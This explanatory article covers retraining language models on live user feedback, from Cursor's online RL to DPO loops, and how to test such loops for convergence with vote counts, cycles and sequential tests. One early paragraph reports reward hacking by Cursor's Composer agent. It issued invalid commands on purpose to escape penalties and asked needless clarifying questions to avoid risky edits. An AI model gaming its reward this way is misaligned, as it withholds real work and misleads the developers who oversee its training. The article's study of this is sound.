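Cursor's developers retrain on user behaviour far more often than the chatbot makers do, with fewer reported problems. Their autocomplete model, Tab, suggests the next change as a programmer types and handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that releasing an updated model and collecting the data for the next update takes no more than two hours.

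They use a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning that makes actions more likely in proportion to their reward. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only if p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two changes (0.79 × 1.28) shows that the total number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%. The main benefit was fewer interruptions.

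Composer, Cursor's coding agent, makes larger changes to a program at the user's request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a new version every five hours, after running tests on it to catch serious regressions. In a trial with live users, the retrained model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

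Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. At first, the developers discarded examples in which it issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. They fixed this by counting such commands as failures. Later, it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. The developers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

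Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to spot with real users than in a simulation, since people who need working code will not put up with it for long. Their examples support this only in part, because the developers discovered the excess of questions through monitoring, not through a fall in the reward. The argument also holds only if the reward captures what users want.

Programming makes that condition easier to meet. A user can run the code, see that it fails and delete it within an hour, whereas someone who receives flattering advice about a business plan may not discover the mistake for a year. Even in programming, the first reaction can mislead. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that optimising its coding assistant, Copilot, for a high acceptance rate could favour many short, simple suggestions. Copilot's developers therefore began to optimise for how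 much accepted code users kept, among other measures. This is a better measure of benefit but still an incomplete one, because kept code can contain a security flaw that nobody has noticed.

### When users' reactions are worth training on

A developer who rejects user feedback altogether usually has to rely on paid annotators or simulated users, and both have weaknesses. Han and colleagues point out that annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, which may not match what ordinary people want. Cursor's developers find it much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it.

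Users also reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. Meta's characters often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. After the developers found this in live conversations, they built imitation and DPO data from the failures and collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model's bias towards English. On a set of difficult cases, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. OpenAI's own tests missed the sycophancy, but users identified it publicly within days.

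In both examples, people interpreted the reaction before deciding what to train on, which is safer than rewarding approval directly. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI notes, but users may also give one to an accurate answer that contains bad news. Meta's heart predictor likewise tended to give low scores to justified refusals.

If a product has too much feedback for people to interpret, the developer can at least limit how far approval can make up for low helpfulness. Suppose a useful answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.1 for hearts, and a cheerful farewell scores 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the farewell scores higher overall, at 0.62 to 0.59. Han and colleagues suggest replacing this weighted sum with a minimum standard of helpfulness. If the minimum is 0.7, the farewell is rejected however many hearts it would attract. The same rule would work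 for choosing the preferred answer in a DPO comparison, provided that the helpfulness score does not itself come from users' approval.

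## Testing whether a running loop has converged

Rising approval does not show that a loop has converged, and neither does a new policy that beats the old one. To judge a loop fairly, a developer needs a plan before the results arrive:

1. Decide what convergence means, and for which users.
2. Keep some prompts and some users out of training.
3. After each round, freeze the new policy and have users compare it with the starting model and every earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy from one round).
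4. Measure variety, length and KL divergence from the starting model.
5. Check an outcome that the feedback does not contain.
6. Continue, stop or roll back, using rules from step 1.

Researchers have tested some of these steps separately, mostly outside DPO. The procedure as a whole is an inference, and nobody seems to have tried it on a live DPO loop.

### Settling the question in advance

Developers can compare successive versions of the policy to see whether it has stopped changing. They also need votes that were not used in training to test whether it has reached the target policy. They need evidence of what happened to users afterwards to test whether the policy serves them.

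It helps to choose one main measure and set limits on the others. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared models in pairs, judging the better one by a majority of metrics such as accuracy, speed and answer length. In 51 of the 57 subjects of the exam benchmark MMLU, at least one set of three metrics produced a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so a majority of metrics may not identify a best version.

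The win rate also depends on the mix of users. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) finds that the winner between two models on Chatbot Arena can depend on the language of the prompt. A product's win rate could therefore rise because it gained Polish-speaking users, even if the policy hadn't changed. Keeping each group's weight fixed across rounds prevents this.

Using fresh prompts guards against a policy that has only learned the old ones. Chen and colleagues reused one set of prompts throughout and suspect that this contributed to the fall in their third round.

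Freezing the policies matters in an A/B test, where randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. If both versions keep learning from the same data, each affects the other. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a platform that recommended more recent content to one group. The other group, whose algorithm had not changed, also began to consume more of it.

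An A/B test can pick the wrong winner when the two algorithms it compares learn from shared data. An algorithm that never tries unfamiliar options looks good because it learns from the other's experiments without showing its own users the options that fail. One suggested check is to move more users gradually to the apparent winner. If overall results get worse, the test was probably misleading. The proof that this can happen covers recommendation algorithms, but a DPO loop that rarely samples unusual answers could benefit in the same way. A developer comparing two loops, for example with different betas, should therefore give each its own training data. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes weighting the shared data instead.

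### Why beating the last version proves little

Suppose each of three new versions wins 60% of comparisons with the one before. If users' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, these gains add up. If preferences are cyclic, version 4 may behave exactly like version 1:

| Version 4's win rate | Against version 1 | Against version 2 | Against version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 77% | 69% | 60% |
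| Cycle | 50% | 40% | 60% |

A developer who tests each version only against its predecessor sees only the last column. The same users should judge every pair of versions at about the same time, because a change in their tastes between rounds can look like a cycle.

Cycles seem to be common on individual prompts but rare between whole models. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to compare models in groups of three. Its choices formed a cycle on 4–8% of instructions, most often when the three models were similarly good. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo produced cycles on 21–23%. When the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models.

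The ranking depended on which model served as the common opponent, and only 20% of models kept the same rank with every opponent. A tournament between all 20 models agreed slightly better with Chatbot Arena's human ranking (a correlation of 96.4%, compared with 95.0% using a common opponent). A tournament with fewer comparisons, which matches each new model with about five opponents of similar strength, did almost as well.

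Results from human votes are similar. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) finds a cycle among weaker models on Chatbot Arena, although GPT-4 beat every other model in the sample. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that allowing for cycles hardly improved predictions of new votes. Small samples can also produce false cycles. When language models played the party game Werewolf in *Game Arena* (2026), samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, but the full results contained none.

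These studies mostly compare separately developed models. Cycles may be more common between rounds of one loop, since each round moves towards whatever beats the current policy.

AI judges complicate the test further because their choices may not follow a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven models to choose between jokes, moral dilemmas and factual items. Random error around a single ranking could not explain the inconsistencies in the models' choices, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted them better. If such a judge's preferences form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), collecting more of its votes would measure the cycle more precisely but not remove it.

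Ranking models by overall score cannot replace direct comparisons between them. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between versions of the same model were more one-sided than the versions' overall scores implied. Based on those scores, one version of Yi-Large had a 55% chance of beating another, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes. In simulations, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate a win rate to within 3 percentage points. Estimates based on votes against other opponents had an error of 2.5 points, regardless of the number of votes.

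### How many votes a comparison needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the size of a test. For votes between two answers, it reduces to

$$n=\left(\frac{2.8\times 0.5}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where δ is the distance from 50% that the test should detect, and 0.5 is the standard deviation of a single vote when the result is close to even. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a 52% win rate, a developer therefore needs (1.4/0.02)², or 4,900 votes.

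| True win rate | Independent votes needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 200 |

Real votes contain less information than this assumes. In the Arena data, 44% of votes between versions of the same model were ties, so getting 4,900 decisive votes would take about 8,750 votes in total. The results also varied more than independent votes would, by a factor of 1.71 in the 2024 data and 1.13 in the 2025 data.

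Repeated votes from one user add less information than votes from new users. If each user votes ten times and any two of their votes have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times what it would be if the votes were independent. The test then needs about 9,300 votes from 930 people instead of 4,900 votes from 4,900 people. Miller found a larger effect on a reading test with many questions about each passage. The true standard error was three times the naive one, so the questions carried a ninth of the information they seemed to. Applying the same correction to votes grouped by user is a safe inference.

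A full tournament of ten checkpoints makes 45 comparisons, and about two pairs would differ "significantly" by chance even if all ten checkpoints were equally good. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library that compares every pair and corrects for this.

### What a 50% result can mean

A 50% win rate can mean that the loop has converged, that the optimiser has stalled, or that the test is too small. With 260 votes split evenly, the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 56%, so a substantial change in either direction is still possible.

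Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, suggests stating how large a change a test could have missed. This is the equivalence bound, the smallest range around "no change" that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. For 4,900 votes split evenly, it is 1.2 points either way. If a developer decides in advance to treat anything within 2 points as no change, about 5,350 votes give an 80% chance of confirming that two equally good policies are within that range.

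Kaplan also tested each model against itself. Two of 40 such tests on one set of questions showed a significant difference, as expected by chance. A developer can do the same by showing users two answers from the same policy. A result far from 50% would point to a fault in the test, such as a layout that favours the answer on the left.

To check whether the optimiser has stalled, a developer could train a copy of the policy on comparisons with an obvious preference, such as one for answers in French. If the copy learns the preference, the optimiser works. This adapts another of Kaplan's checks, in which Kaplan trained models on data containing known proportions of harmful advice to find out how small a change the test could detect.

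A policy can get stuck even when the optimiser works, like the one that always summarised the job application letter. One check, based on the DPO loss, is to compare the preferences predicted by the implicit rewards with users' votes, which should match at the target policy. Suppose the stuck policy gives praise once in a million answers. With beta at 0.5 and the starting model as the reference, the implicit rewards predict that 99.9% of users prefer the summary to praise, but only 27% do.

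This check is untested. It needs a fixed reference, preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model, and some answers that the policy rarely gives. A small mismatch would not prove failure. In one dataset of human choices between summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between two answers from the same policy were 1.17 times as decisive as expected, though part of the data did not show this.

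### Checking the result too early

The sample-size formula assumes that the developer looks at the result once. If two policies are equally good and the developer checks ten times at equal intervals, stopping at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to 19%. With 100 checks, it is 37%.

Sequential tests solve this problem. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) introduced p-values for A/B tests that remain valid whenever the developer stops, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) covers a broader family of such methods. A simple version keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each vote for the new policy multiplies the score by 1.04, and each vote for the old one multiplies it by 0.96. If users are evenly split, the expected score stays at 1, and the chance that the actual score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The developer can therefore check after every vote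 and declare an improvement once the score reaches 20.

If the new policy's true win rate is 52%, this takes about 3,700 votes on average, though an unlucky test can take far longer. The guarantee again requires independent votes, so the simplest approach is to count one vote per user. Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues tested a related method at Adobe on simulated data and thousands of real experiments (*Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, 2023). Sequential tests are thus well established for websites, and they should also be usable for votes on chatbot answers. But a test that stops early may capture only users' first impressions, which can fade.

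### Measures besides the win rate

KL divergence does not show whether the policy has moved in the right direction. For the letter prompt, the target policy at a beta of 0.5 and the stuck policy are both about 0.5 units from the starting policy, but their answers differ in variety. Two answers from the starting policy are of the same type 46% of the time, compared with 65% for the target policy and 100% for the stuck one. Some loss of variety is therefore normal, and the developer should check whether the loss is greater than users' votes can justify.

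Developers should track answer length from the first round. *AIPO* (2024) found that splitting the same amount of data into more rounds improved performance but made answers much longer.

Tracking several measures separately can reveal a trade-off that their average hides. *POET* (2025) used rounds of DPO to train a model that rewrites requests for an image generator. Every measure improved for six rounds, but then image quality fell while the match between image and text kept improving. Training had used the whole dataset once by the sixth round, so the later decline may come from repeating the data.

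An average score can hide a change in one kind of behaviour. In a preliminary run reported by Kaplan, training on harmful medical advice made the model clearly more self-interested but did not change its overall score across seven kinds of behaviour. The effect of training can also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. When three quarters of the training answers were harmful, the share of acceptable answers about self-interest fell by 1 point with reasoning switched on and by 30 points with it switched off. This was supervised training, not DPO, but any policy can have more than one mode, so a developer should test each mode that users can select.

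The most important extra measure is an outcome that the feedback does not include. For the letter, this could be whether the applicant got an interview, and for code, whether hidden tests pass. For a customer-service request, it could be whether the booking actually changed, which Kongsilp's simulated customers could not see.

### When to collect new feedback

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used regular checks to decide when to stop training and ask for more feedback. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments. A stronger Claude model acted as the expert, and a weaker grader scored the answers during training. They used reinforcement learning instead of DPO, and no human users took part.

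Every 50 training steps, the expert scored 100 new answers. Training continued unless the average score had clearly fallen since the last checkpoint, in which case the researchers collected fresh expert feedback on the current policy's answers and rewrote the grader's instructions. They checked this often because they found over-optimisation hard to reverse.

The results depended on how the grader used the feedback. For the stories, stopping at the first decline achieved 8% of the improvement that training directly on the expert's scores would have achieved, and rewriting the grader's instructions achieved up to 35%. For the experiment plans, rewriting did no better than stopping. Retraining the grader on the expert's feedback achieved 80% to 100% in both tasks, but those runs renewed the feedback on a fixed schedule. The study therefore supports renewing feedback on the newest answers, but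 does not show that waiting for a decline is better than following a schedule.

Estimates made without new expert scores were unreliable. A calculation from the training updates usually predicted improvement even while the expert's score was falling, and some runs failed suddenly when stories became extremely long or switched language. Each method was tested in only one or two runs.

In a DPO loop with live users, the equivalent would be to collect a small random sample of side-by-side votes on the newest answers after every round. If a reward model does the labelling, the developer should also check its accuracy on those votes, because Meta's reward models were noticeably less accurate on later batches of comparisons. These rules are inferences from other kinds of training.

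### Continue, stop or roll back

A developer can reasonably continue training while the new policy beats the starting model, no earlier checkpoint beats the new policy, and the outside outcome does not get worse. They can stop once several rounds in a row show no change larger than a margin chosen in advance, the optimiser passes its check, and the predicted preferences match held-out votes.

Rolling back is right when an earlier checkpoint clearly wins or the outside outcome falls below its limit. Every checkpoint is therefore worth keeping. In *Timo* (2024), accuracy on time-related maths problems fell from 63.9% to 62.1% and then 57.8% over three rounds of iterative DPO, so the first round's model did best. *S-SPPO* (2026) starts each round from the checkpoint with the highest win rate on held-out prompts, although a small AI judge decides the winners.

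After a rollback, the developer can still use the newer feedback. Ye and Benton restarted training from the original model with graders from different stages of an earlier run. Training with graders that had learned from the later policies' answers recovered all of the possible improvement, but training with the first grader did not.

Monitoring should continue after training stops, since users' tastes can change. Many products can collect a sample of 260 votes a month, but a sample that size would reliably detect only shifts of about 9 points or more. A loop that is still training needs to be observed for more than a few good rounds, because some of Kongsilp's assistants declined only after the first two weeks.

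The table matches common symptoms with their causes. Most of the tests for telling the causes apart are inferences. The last column gives the support for each remedy.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that separates them | Remedy | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each version beats the last but not the first | Cyclic preferences, or tastes that changed between rounds | Have current users compare all checkpoints | Smaller updates for a cycle, less weight on old comparisons for changed tastes | Theory and simulations |
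| Win rate stays near 50% | Convergence, a stalled optimiser, a small test, or opposite effects in different groups | Equivalence bound, training on an obvious preference, results by group | Stop, repair the training, collect more votes, or treat the groups separately | Inferred |
| Reward model's scores rise but users' votes do not | Over-optimisation, or an out-of-date reward model | Check its accuracy on new votes about both old and new answers: over-optimisation mainly affects the new ones | Retrain it on new votes, then restart from an earlier policy | Tested with reinforcement learning |
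| Users' votes rise but the outside outcome falls | Users cannot see the outcome, or enjoy answers that do not help them | Show users the outcome and ask again | Train on later outcomes or expert judgements | Inferred |
| Answers grow longer every round | Users want more detail, or the labeller favours length | Have users compare long and short answers with the same content | A length penalty if the labeller is at fault | Tested with iterative DPO |
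| Two sampled answers are nearly always alike | A clear favourite, a refreshed reference, or a stuck policy | Have users compare the usual answer with rarer ones, and repeat a round with the starting model as reference | No change for a clear favourite, otherwise a fixed reference or more varied answers | Theory |
| Quality falls after several rounds | Reused prompts, or labelling errors that have built up | Repeat the last round with new prompts, then with checked labels | New prompts, or a restart on corrected comparisons | Inferred |
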